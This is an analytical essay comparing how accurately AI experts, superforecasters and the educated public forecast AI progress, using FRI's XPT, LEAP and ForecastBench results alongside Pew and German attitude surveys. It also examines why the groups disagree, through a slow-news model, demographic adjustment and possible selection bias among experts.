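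The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The educated members of the public whom the institute used as a baseline scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

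Experts and superforecasters beat the public by a similar margin, so the result can't show whether subject knowledge or forecasting practice matters more. Both groups also had advantages unrelated to either. The tournament rewarded accuracy, encouraged participants to write out their reasoning and put them in teams to discuss it.

Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than the typical participant. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

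FRI explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-changing quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions may also explain much of the public's poor result. Someone who gives an unlikely event a 20% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 when it doesn't happen, a hundred times the penalty for saying 2%. Laypeople often give rare events high probabilities when they answer in percentages, as FRI's experiment on extinction risk showed. They could therefore score badly on 38 questions like these without being worse at judging the pace of AI.

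### Who the XPT's public was

In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), Williams describes a public survey that ran alongside the XPT tournament in 2022. The respondents were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, who answered a subset of the tournament's questions. They are almost certainly the baseline group in the accuracy report, whom FRI describes as educated members of the general public. They don't represent all adults, and they are not the people on LEAP's panel.

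The graduates didn't have to explain their forecasts, and some of their answers look hasty. Their median forecasts were that humanity would go extinct in 2500 and that 9 billion more people would be born before then. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, there would be about 62 billion births by 2500, nearly seven times the graduates' number. For the experts and superforecasters, the same calculation gives three to four times as many births as they forecast.

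Birth rates may fall, so a forecast below the constant-rate figure isn't necessarily a mistake. But Williams considers 9 billion too pessimistic even if humanity ends in 2500. In a model the post cites, a fertility rate of 1.2 children per woman, about half the current world average, still leads to at least 10 billion births before 2200. Many graduates probably answered the two questions without checking one against the other. A sample that spent more time on them might have given answers closer to those of the tournament's participants.

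### The XPT's questions about AI

Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests: *MATH*, *MMLU*, *QuALITY* and the International Mathematical Olympiad. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes *MATH* as a set of problems from mathematics contests and *MMLU* as a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. *QuALITY* tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth question was when an AI would win gold at the Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

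| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, so the experts clearly did better. Comparing the two groups is fairer than comparing either with a forecaster who says 50% every time, whose score of 0.25 would be far better than both. A test score can take many values, so even a good forecaster may give a modest probability to the one that occurs.

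Both groups expected too little progress. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU, checked in 2022, were also much too low, with the actual scores near the top of the range that forecasters had thought possible.

FRI's post doesn't give the public's probabilities for these four outcomes, and the public's poor overall result isn't a good guide to them. The public could have been the least accurate group across all 38 questions and still the most accurate on these four, because having no firm view can help when something surprising happens. For example, a graduate who knew nothing about AI and gave the Olympiad gold a 20% chance would have beaten the median expert on that question. In GovAI's 2018 survey, the US public gave human-level AI a better than even chance by 2028, so some laypeople may well have given such outcomes higher probabilities than the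 specialists did.

### ForecastBench

FRI's ForecastBench tests AI systems and also compares superforecasters with the public. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each had an hour to answer 20 questions picked at random from a set of 200. The 39 superforecasters worked on the same set for nine days, and about halfway through they could read one another's forecasts and discuss them.

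Half of the score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics, and half from "market" questions, which FRI takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The scores below are for each group's median forecast.

| Brier score | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
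| Superforecasters' skill, with the public as reference | 23% | 17% | 21% |

An overall gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Still, the public's median was more accurate than the superforecasters' on 22% of the questions. It was also far better than forecasting 50% every time. Relative to that baseline, the public's skill score was 52% and the superforecasters' was 62%.

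The gap looks smaller than the one in the XPT, partly because ForecastBench scores each group's median forecast, while the XPT result describes individuals. On average, 49 laypeople but only eight superforecasters answered each question, so more of the laypeople's errors cancelled out. But the public had about three minutes per question and couldn't discuss it, so some of the superforecasters' lead must come from their extra time and discussion.

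Part of the market score measures agreement with other forecasters. When a market question has no answer yet, Karger and colleagues compare each forecast with the latest crowd forecast on the website the question came from. They reasonably argue that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the deadline approaches, but a group that correctly disagreed with the crowd would lose points in the meantime.

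A bigger limitation is that ForecastBench has no group of AI experts and most of its questions aren't about AI. Its datasets cover armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and facts from Wikipedia. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record a month later and whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent. Superforecasters' lead on these questions is good evidence of general forecasting skill. In the XPT, though, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts overall but much less accurate on AI.

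The public's median forecast was second on the leaderboard when ForecastBench began, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd. The public hadn't become less accurate, because AI systems had overtaken a set of human answers from 2024. Bastani and colleagues had also begun to adjust scores for difficulty, since the newer systems were answering different questions. A forecaster now loses less for a mistake on a hard question and gains less for success on an easy one. On that measure the superforecasters scored 0.081. (The leaderboard has since adopted a scale that Epoch AI describes, on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.)

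In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system came from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one measured between them would arise by chance 41% of the time.

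Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI was comparing new systems with forecasts made in July 2024 by superforecasters "working largely alone". The age of the forecasts is a weakness, which FRI also lists, because the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. The objection about working alone is only partly fair, since the superforecasters spent about half of the nine days in a group. FRI planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026. Its list of planned changes doesn't include a new survey of the public, so the public will still be judged on its answers from 2024.

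The near-tie is also early evidence on LEAP's question about when an AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2033. One superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment expected the final improvement to be "brutally hard for AI". In July 2026, no system had a statistically clear overall lead, but Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 submissions ranked above them in preliminary results on dataset questions. If an AI wins overall before 2028, all three medians will have been too late, the public's by the most.

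### LEAP forecasts that outcomes can already test

FRI has apparently not yet published a scored comparison of the three groups' LEAP forecasts. The clearest early test is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's respondents forecast what the best score would be by 1 January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%.

| Source of forecast | Forecast | Error in percentage points |
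|---|---|---|
| No change from LEAP's baseline | 19% | 21.7 |
| LEAP public, median | 27% | 13.7 |
| LEAP experts, median | 31% | 9.7 |
| Straight line from June 2024 to April 2025, extended | 34% | 6.7 |
| AI Digest survey, median | 40% | 0.7 |

The experts' error was 29% smaller than the public's. But both groups would have been more accurate if they had simply extended the recent trend of 1.8 points a month. The XPT's participants would also have done better on their questions by extending recent trends.

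The most accurate forecast in the table came from 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, roughly a year before the outcome. They followed AI closely, most were early in their careers, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. They may have benefited from a better starting value. The survey's figures, at least after an update, included a 24% score by OpenAI's o3 model, while LEAP listed 19%. If LEAP's experts had expected the same 12-point rise from 24%, they would have forecast 36%.

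FRI has promised to keep using the April 2025 FrontierMath problems, so changes to the test should not affect later comparisons. Scores on a corrected or harder set would not be comparable. Small changes to the test are unlikely to affect which group is closer at the end of 2027, because the groups' medians for that date are 17 points apart. They could have affected the 2025 result, for which the medians differed by four points.

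The Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 8 forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are for the end of 2026, so they can only be judged provisionally so far. The public's median forecast (3 hours) is closest to the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured in May, with a difference of 6 minutes. The experts' median (3.4 hours) was off by 18 minutes and the superforecasters' (3.5 hours) by 24 minutes.

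This lead probably won't last, because the forecasts were for the year's highest figure, which a better model can only raise. Experts move ahead of the public once the record passes 3 hours and 12 minutes, and superforecasters move ahead of experts at 3 hours and 27 minutes. If the record doubled every four months, as it has recently on METR's chart, it would pass both thresholds in about three weeks and be near 12 hours by the end of December. Superforecasters would then be the most accurate, but all three groups would have missed by more than eight hours, so the half hour between their medians would hardly matter.

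The uncertainty in the measurement is also larger than the gap between the groups' forecasts. Naam's figure for the same model is nearly an hour higher, and METR's newer, longer tasks could change the estimate even though the model's abilities haven't changed. FRI will have to decide which version of the test to use before it can say which group was more accurate.

### When expecting more progress is enough to win

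So far, higher forecasts about AI have usually been more accurate than lower ones. A group can therefore be more accurate because it understands the technology or because it expects a lot of progress in every field.

Suppose two groups forecast AI's scores on three tests. Group A knows nothing about the tests and forecasts 40% for each. Group B knows exactly how far apart the three scores will be but underestimates how fast AI is improving.

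| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Group A's average error | Group B's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's forecast | 40% | 40% | 40% | | |
| Group B's forecast | 15% | 25% | 35% | | |
| Result if progress is fast | 30% | 40% | 50% | 6.7 points | 15 points |
| Result if progress is slow | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20 points | 5 points |

When AI progresses quickly, a more optimistic group can forecast more accurately than a more knowledgeable one. More tests from the same period wouldn't show whether the group was knowledgeable or just optimistic, because the general speed of AI progress would affect all the results together. Telling knowledge from optimism requires testing forecasts about a period or field in which progress was slow.

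The XPT's climate questions provide one. They had the opposite result from the AI questions, as progress fell short of the forecasts.

| | Actual, 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields. That made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall. The pattern fits the idea that specialists expect a lot from their own subject, which is a reason not to attribute all of the experts' accuracy on AI to knowledge. It doesn't prove that the AI experts were merely optimistic, because different experts answered in each field.

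In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores. They were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference could be chance. Forecasting higher scores had no clear advantage because the group's forecasts were already high. The median forecast was too low for tests of cybersecurity (62%, against an actual 82%) and everyday computer use (60% against 72.6%), but too high for a test of software repairs (88% against 80.9%).

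Even these respondents underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. So people who follow AI closely can predict test scores well and still misjudge AI's effects on business and public opinion. Most of the AI results that favour experts over the public or superforecasters concern test scores.

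On a few LEAP questions, knowing more about the subject would lower a forecast, while optimism about AI would raise it. For example, experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs would account for 1.6% of drug sales in 2027, below the public's forecast of 2.5%, because approval takes so long. If the share turns out to be close to zero, experts will have been more accurate because they gave a lower forecast, which general optimism about AI could not explain.

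### Accuracy within LEAP's public sample

Another approach is to ask whether laypeople with good forecasting records agree with the experts. Agreement would be some reason to trust the experts' forecasts before the outcomes are known. Murphy and colleagues tested this with the 832 laypeople whose earlier accuracy they had measured.

Across LEAP's forecasts, the correlations between people's earlier accuracy and their answers ranged from −0.2 to 0.27. A correlation of 0.27 means accuracy accounts for about 7% of the variation in answers. With 832 people, a correlation beyond about ±0.07 is unlikely to be due to chance, so more and less accurate forecasters did differ on some questions, but not in a consistent direction. Their earlier accuracy is therefore not evidence for either the experts' forecasts of faster progress or the public's forecasts of slower progress.

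Similarly, in the XPT, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw for humanity by 2100.

Both tests are less sensitive because a score from 24 or 38 questions partly reflects luck. If luck accounted for half of the variation in LEAP's accuracy scores, a measured correlation of 0.27 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.38 with people's real ability. That would be a moderate relationship, but the negative correlations would grow in the same proportion, so good forecasters would still not consistently take one side.

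## Why the public and experts differ

The public in LEAP's surveys expects less of AI than experts do on most practical measures, but in older surveys the public expected human-level AI decades sooner than researchers did. An explanation of the gap has to fit both results, which seem to conflict. Laypeople may expect less because they dislike AI or because they hear about its progress late. They also differ from experts in age, sex and education, and those traits could matter more than expertise. The experts could also be the unusual group, since people who expect little from AI are unlikely to make a career of it.

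### How attitudes differ

In Pew's 2024 surveys, experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on some parts of life but only slightly more hopeful about its effect on others. The table's figures come from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

| Expect a positive effect on | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 points |
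| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 points |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 points |
| Schools | 61% | 24% | 37 points |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 points |
| News | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 points |

The public's low figures partly reflect indecision. On AI's overall effect on the country, 35% of the public expected harm, while 49% either thought the good and bad would balance or weren't sure, compared with 29% of experts. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about elections, with 61% expecting harm compared with 50%.

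The public was more likely than experts to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (64% against 39%). Dislike of AI may not fully explain this gap, because the public's pessimism varied by occupation. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. The public was more pessimistic than experts about teachers (43% against 31%) but much less pessimistic about truck drivers (33% against 62%) and lawyers (23% against 38%).

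The groups also share many worries. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. In each group, 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions. The groups differed more on job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of experts.

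Experts can be more worried than the public about some effects of AI. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked a national sample of US adults and a group of technology experts about AI's effects by 2040. Among the experts, 70% expected AI to do more harm than good to the distribution of wealth, compared with 37% of the public. The experts were also more worried about privacy (79% against 66%) but less worried about employment (43% against 55%). The experts were not a scientific sample, so the results can't be generalized to all experts, but they are a reason to doubt that experts are optimistic about everything.

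In LEAP's Wave 8, experts and the public also differed on some questions and agreed on others. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 72.7% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. Similarly, 58.3% of experts expected it to make people better at making difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public. But about two thirds of both experts and the public expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

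Pew's results on that last subject look different. 57% of the public respondents were highly concerned about AI weakening connections between people, compared with 37% of the experts. But Pew asked a different question, about concern, and someone can expect relationships to suffer without worrying much about it. Perhaps more experts than laypeople take that view.

### Whether dislike lowers forecasts

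People who dislike AI might understate its prospects, either from wishful thinking or as a protest. If so, the public's low forecasts would reflect how people feel about AI more than what they expect from it.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) measured expectations and attitudes separately in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 German adults and 119 academics working on AI, most of them also in Germany. Each person saw 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI creates many jobs". They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true. The average answers below have been converted to a scale from −100 to 100.

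| | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Usefulness | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The academics expected more from AI and liked it more, which fits the explanation that dislike lowers expectations. If that explanation is right, people who value AI less should also expect less from it within each group. Among the public, however, the correlation between likelihood and value was only 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Laypeople who saw more risk gave slightly higher likelihoods (a correlation of 0.21), as did those who saw more usefulness (0.14). Perceived risk and usefulness may both accompany high expectations but offset each other in people's overall judgments of AI's value.

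Careless answers probably don't obscure a strong relationship. The public's value ratings had a correlation of −0.75 with risk and 0.87 with usefulness, so the survey could detect strong relationships. Still, the median layperson finished in under ten minutes, or about eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings. Many of the statements also describe social changes that a person could expect without expecting fast technical progress.

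Among the academics, the correlation between likelihood and value was 0.39. So if how much people like AI affects their forecasts, it is more likely to be raising the experts' forecasts than lowering the public's. The correlation could also arise because researchers who expect their work to succeed come to value it more.

Brauner and colleagues emphasise that the two groups weigh risks and benefits differently. In their equation for the public, usefulness has about twice the influence of risk on overall value:

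value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × usefulness

For academics, usefulness has about three times the influence of risk on how they value AI. The public values AI less because it sees more risk and less benefit in it, not because of how it weighs the two. Putting the academics' average ratings (0.193 for risk and 0.153 for usefulness) into the public's equation gives a value of almost exactly zero, slightly above the academics' own −4. This fits the idea that people's attitudes follow from what they think AI will do at least as well as it fits the reverse.

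If dislike of AI lowered the public's forecasts of progress, it should presumably raise its forecasts of harm. In LEAP, though, the public put the chance of a deadly or very costly AI disaster at 35%, far below the experts' 62%. In Pew's survey, by contrast, 35% of the public and 20% of the experts thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans. Pew didn't define "major harm", so answers could reflect general unease, while LEAP set minimum levels of deaths or damage.

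Superforecasters had the most positive view of AI's effect on the country in Wave 8, but in the first three waves they tended to forecast slightly less progress than experts. Comparing individuals would be a better test. FRI collected attitudes and forecasts from the same people in Wave 8, so it could check whether laypeople who disliked AI gave later dates for the eight-hour software tasks.

### Brilliant machines and useful ones

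However, the German public rated 21 of the 71 statements as more likely than the academics did, including several about superhuman or uncontrollable machines. The table shows the average likelihood ratings for some of the statements.

| In ten years, AI | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| is beyond human control | −24 | 18 |
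| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 |
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 79 | 47 |
| helps me with my tasks | 87 | 39 |
| improves our health | 69 | 20 |
| is humorous | 44 | −18 |

Only about 25 academics rated each statement, so a gap of less than roughly 28 points could be chance. The gaps in the rows on intelligence and driving are therefore too small to support conclusions, but most of the others are too large to dismiss as chance.

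People who are unsure tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale. This would make the public's answers higher than the academics' on anything the academics think very unlikely, and lower on anything the academics think very likely. It probably explains part of the pattern. The public gave the destruction of humanity an average value of −43 on a scale that went down to −100, which is hard to explain if everyone was reading carefully. But answers near the middle can't explain why the public thought AI would probably escape human control while the academics thought it probably wouldn't, or why the groups disagreed in the opposite direction about humour.

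Pew Research Center found that 40% of US adults thought AI was likely to think independently within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought this was unlikely. But only 17% of the public thought AI was very or extremely likely to make people more productive, compared with 74% of experts.

Differences in the questions help explain why the public can seem both ahead of experts and behind them. Questions about human-level AI can lead respondents to imagine an artificial mind, while most of LEAP's questions are about practical results. A layperson who thinks AI is clever and dangerous but not very useful in an office could easily give an early date for human-level AI and a low forecast for AI use at work.

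Brauner and colleagues suggest that dramatic media stories shape the public's views. That is plausible, but their survey didn't measure what anyone read or watched. Respondents may also have used AI and not found it very useful.

### How views changed between two waves

If the public gets news about AI later than experts do, its forecasts should follow theirs after a delay. The best LEAP evidence on this comes from a question FRI asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040.

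The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which runs from 5 to 10 in LEAP's version. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Respondents divide 100% probability among the levels, and FRI calculates the average level. In Wave 8, experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, leaving 30% for the lower levels.

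| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. In 2025, more superforecasters chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level than any other (38%). In 2026, their most common choice was "technology of the century" (43%).

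The changes among experts and superforecasters are probably real. About a quarter of the 264 who answered both times moved by more than one level, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9 for individual changes. If around 50 of them were superforecasters, the margins of error would be about 0.12 for the experts' average change and 0.25 for the superforecasters'. Chance could account for most of the public's rise of 0.07, even in a sample of several hundred.

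### Carroll's model of slow news

Economists have studied a similar delay in people's expectations of inflation. Christopher Carroll's *Macroeconomic Expectations of Households and Professional Forecasters* (2003) compares news to an infection that reaches some households before others. In each period, a fraction λ of households come across the professional forecast and adopt it, and the rest keep their old forecast. The average household forecast is then:

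*M*ₜ = λ*F*ₜ + (1 − λ)*M*ₜ₋₁

*M*ₜ is the households' average forecast in the current period, *M*ₜ₋₁ is their average in the previous one, and *F*ₜ is the current professional forecast. Carroll estimated λ at about 0.27 per quarter, so a typical household updated roughly once a year.

At that rate, about 61% of the public would adopt the experts' view over nine months (1 − 0.73³). LEAP's public started at 7.18 and the experts ended at 8.06, so closing 61% of that 0.88 gap would have raised the public's average to about 7.7. It rose only to 7.25, which implies that 8% adopted the experts' view. At this slower pace, the public would need more than six years to close half the gap if the experts' view stayed the same.

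News spreading at the speed Carroll measured would also create only a small gap. When the professional forecast rises by a steady amount *g* each quarter, households in the model eventually trail it by *g*(1 − λ)/λ. The experts' rating rose by about 0.07 per quarter, so the public should trail by about 0.18 under this model. The actual gap was 0.81 in spring 2026, which suggests that either the news spreads much more slowly than inflation forecasts do or most of the gap has another cause.

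The model fits the surveys on human-level AI even less well. Researchers have been moving their forecasts earlier, so if the public were only behind on the news, its forecasts would be later than theirs. In 2018, the public's forecast was 35 years earlier than the researchers'.

The public probably learns more slowly about AI than about inflation. Newspapers regularly report professional inflation forecasts, and most people can use them when they shop or borrow. AI has no equally familiar forecast, and news coverage mixes experts' views with predictions from company leaders and their critics. LEAP's participants are better placed because, according to Murphy and colleagues, they can compare their forecasts with other participants' once FRI reports the results. If many of the participants from the public made this comparison, it did not persuade them.

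Two waves are too few to test the model properly. Superforecasters moved 70% of the way to the experts' final position, about what the model predicts for Carroll's households. But superforecasters presumably read about new AI systems themselves, and when two groups react to the same events, one can appear to be copying the other.

A good test would need the same question asked in perhaps ten or more survey waves. Researchers could then check whether changes in the experts' forecasts come before changes in the public's, and not the reverse, as the model implies. The model also implies that in each wave most people keep their previous answer and a few switch to the experts' figure, so small changes by nearly everybody would count against it. Carroll found that households' inflation forecasts were closer to professionals' when newspapers ran more stories about inflation, and researchers could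 repeat that comparison with forecasts and stories about AI.

An experiment would give a quicker answer. FRI could show a random half of its public participants the experts' median forecast from the previous wave before asking for their own. If those people moved most of the way to the experts' median and stayed there in later waves, lack of information would be a good explanation for the disagreement. If they kept their own view after reading it, the disagreement would have to have another cause.

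### Comparing similar people

Experts on AI differ from the public in many ways besides knowing about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 74% of its experts were men, 86% had postgraduate education, 79% were under 45 and 40% were still students. In the German study, the median age was 36.5 for the academics and 51 for the public. If young, highly educated men expect more from AI whatever their job, expertise does not explain all of the gap.

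Bryan Caplan dealt with the same problem in *Systematically Biased Beliefs about Economics* (2002), which compared economists with the US public. To test the objection that economists favour free trade because they are well paid and have secure jobs, he estimated how much economists and laypeople would differ if they had the same income, education, sex and other traits, and found that most of the disagreement remained.

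For AI, the calculation would start by combining experts and the public in one dataset and fitting an equation such as this one:

forecast = *a* + *b* × expert + *c* × age + *d* × male + *e* × postgraduate + *f* × AI use

"Expert", "male" and "postgraduate" are 1 for people with the trait and 0 for everyone else. Setting "expert" to 0 and the other traits to the experts' averages gives the forecast expected from laypeople who resemble experts. The coefficient *b* is the remaining gap between that forecast and the experts' average. Suppose the experts' average forecast for AI-assisted work hours is 8 points above the public's, and *b* is 5. Differences in age, sex, education and AI use would then account for the other 3 points. Caplan also used this kind of equation to estimate what the public would believe if it kept its own age, sex and income but had an economist's training.

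Pew's published figures are enough to do a simple version of the calculation for an attitude, using sex alone. The table shows who expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 63% | 22% |
| Women | 36% | 12% |
| Everyone | 56% | 17% |

Men make up about 78% of the experts who gave their sex as male or female. If the public had the same mix, about 20% of it would expect a positive effect (0.78 × 22% + 0.22 × 12%), which would reduce the 39-point gap by only 3 points. If the experts were half men and half women, their figure would fall to about 50%, reducing the gap by 6 or 7 points. This reduction is larger because men's and women's views differ more among experts than among the public. On medical care, a public with the experts' mix of men and women would be about 6 points more positive, which would still leave most of a 40-point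 gap.

Education and technical experience may matter more. *Appendix C* of Zhang and Dafoe's report on their 2018 survey of Americans estimates that support for developing AI was 0.17 standard deviations higher among men than women, 0.18 higher among college graduates than people with at most a high school education, and 0.30 higher among people with computer science or programming experience than those without. A male graduate who could program would score 0.65 standard deviations above a woman with none of these traits, if they were otherwise alike. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a further analysis of the German public sample, reports that demographic traits and personal attitudes affect how people see AI's risks and benefits.

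These results are about attitudes, and the same traits might affect forecasts differently. In the 2018 survey, people with a computer science or engineering degree gave a slightly lower chance of human-level AI by 2028 than everyone else did. Making the public more like experts could therefore have narrowed the gap on that question by lowering the public's forecast.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI forecasts that uses Caplan's adjustment. FRI's weights match each group to its own population, which preserves the differences between the groups instead of adjusting for them. FRI already has the age, sex and education of both groups, so it could make most of the adjustment with existing data, but it would probably have to ask about AI use.

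Including AI use in the equation would make the result harder to interpret. People may expect more from AI because they use it, or use it because they expect it to be helpful. In the second case, adjusting for AI use would remove part of the disagreement the researchers want to explain. They could report the gap with and without that adjustment. They would also need enough laypeople who resemble the experts. If LEAP's public included only a handful of men under 40 with doctorates, the researchers would have to estimate such men's views from the answers of quite different people.

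### Whether the experts are unusual

The gap between the public and experts may reflect biases among the experts as well as mistakes by the public. People who think AI will transform the world have more reason to study it, and once they work in the field, they gain money, status and research funding if others share that belief. Experts with the strongest views may also be more willing to answer surveys.

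Pew's first invitations to experts brought in very few completed surveys, so it rewrote them to stress the topic's importance and, after a trial with 400 people, offered a $25 gift card. The final response rate was 12%. Invitations that stress the topic's importance may attract the people who care about it most. Murphy and colleagues note that the researchers who responded to AI Impacts' 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and that less experienced, less cited researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner.

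Some evidence suggests that career interest affects experts' views. In Pew's survey, 63% of experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. McClain and colleagues also found that 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. But working for a company can't explain much of the gap between experts and the public, only 17% of whom expected a positive effect. Career interest also fits poorly with experts' views on regulation, since 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

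LEAP's results also suggest that career interest doesn't drive experts' forecasts. Industry staff have more to gain from fast AI progress than economists and policy researchers do, yet the four expert communities gave similar forecasts. However, the panel includes few people from the leading AI companies, where the financial stakes are highest. The leaders of such companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of LEAP's experts reject. These leaders may know something the panel doesn't, but they also have the most to gain from a bold prediction.

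Agreement between the communities is much weaker evidence about whether choice of field explains the gap. FRI found many of its economists and policy researchers through their work on AI, so all four communities could contain too many people who find AI exciting, and comparing the communities would not reveal this. The gap disappears on at least one question, AI-assisted work hours, when the experts are the Chicago Fed paper's economists.

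Superforecasters are a useful check on the experts because nobody chose them for their interest in AI. They began with a lower estimate of AI's impact than the experts and then moved most of the way towards them, which suggests that the experts' view is not only professional enthusiasm. Experts have also tended to underestimate AI's test scores so far, so if enthusiasm did raise their forecasts, it made them more accurate.

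A survey could separate the effect of technical knowledge from the effect of choosing to work on AI by including computer scientists in other fields, such as databases or computer networks. They understand software and can follow AI research, but their careers depend less on AI's success. If their forecasts were close to those of AI researchers, that would suggest that technical knowledge produces the gap with the public. Forecasts closer to the public's would suggest that much of the gap comes from who decides to work on AI.
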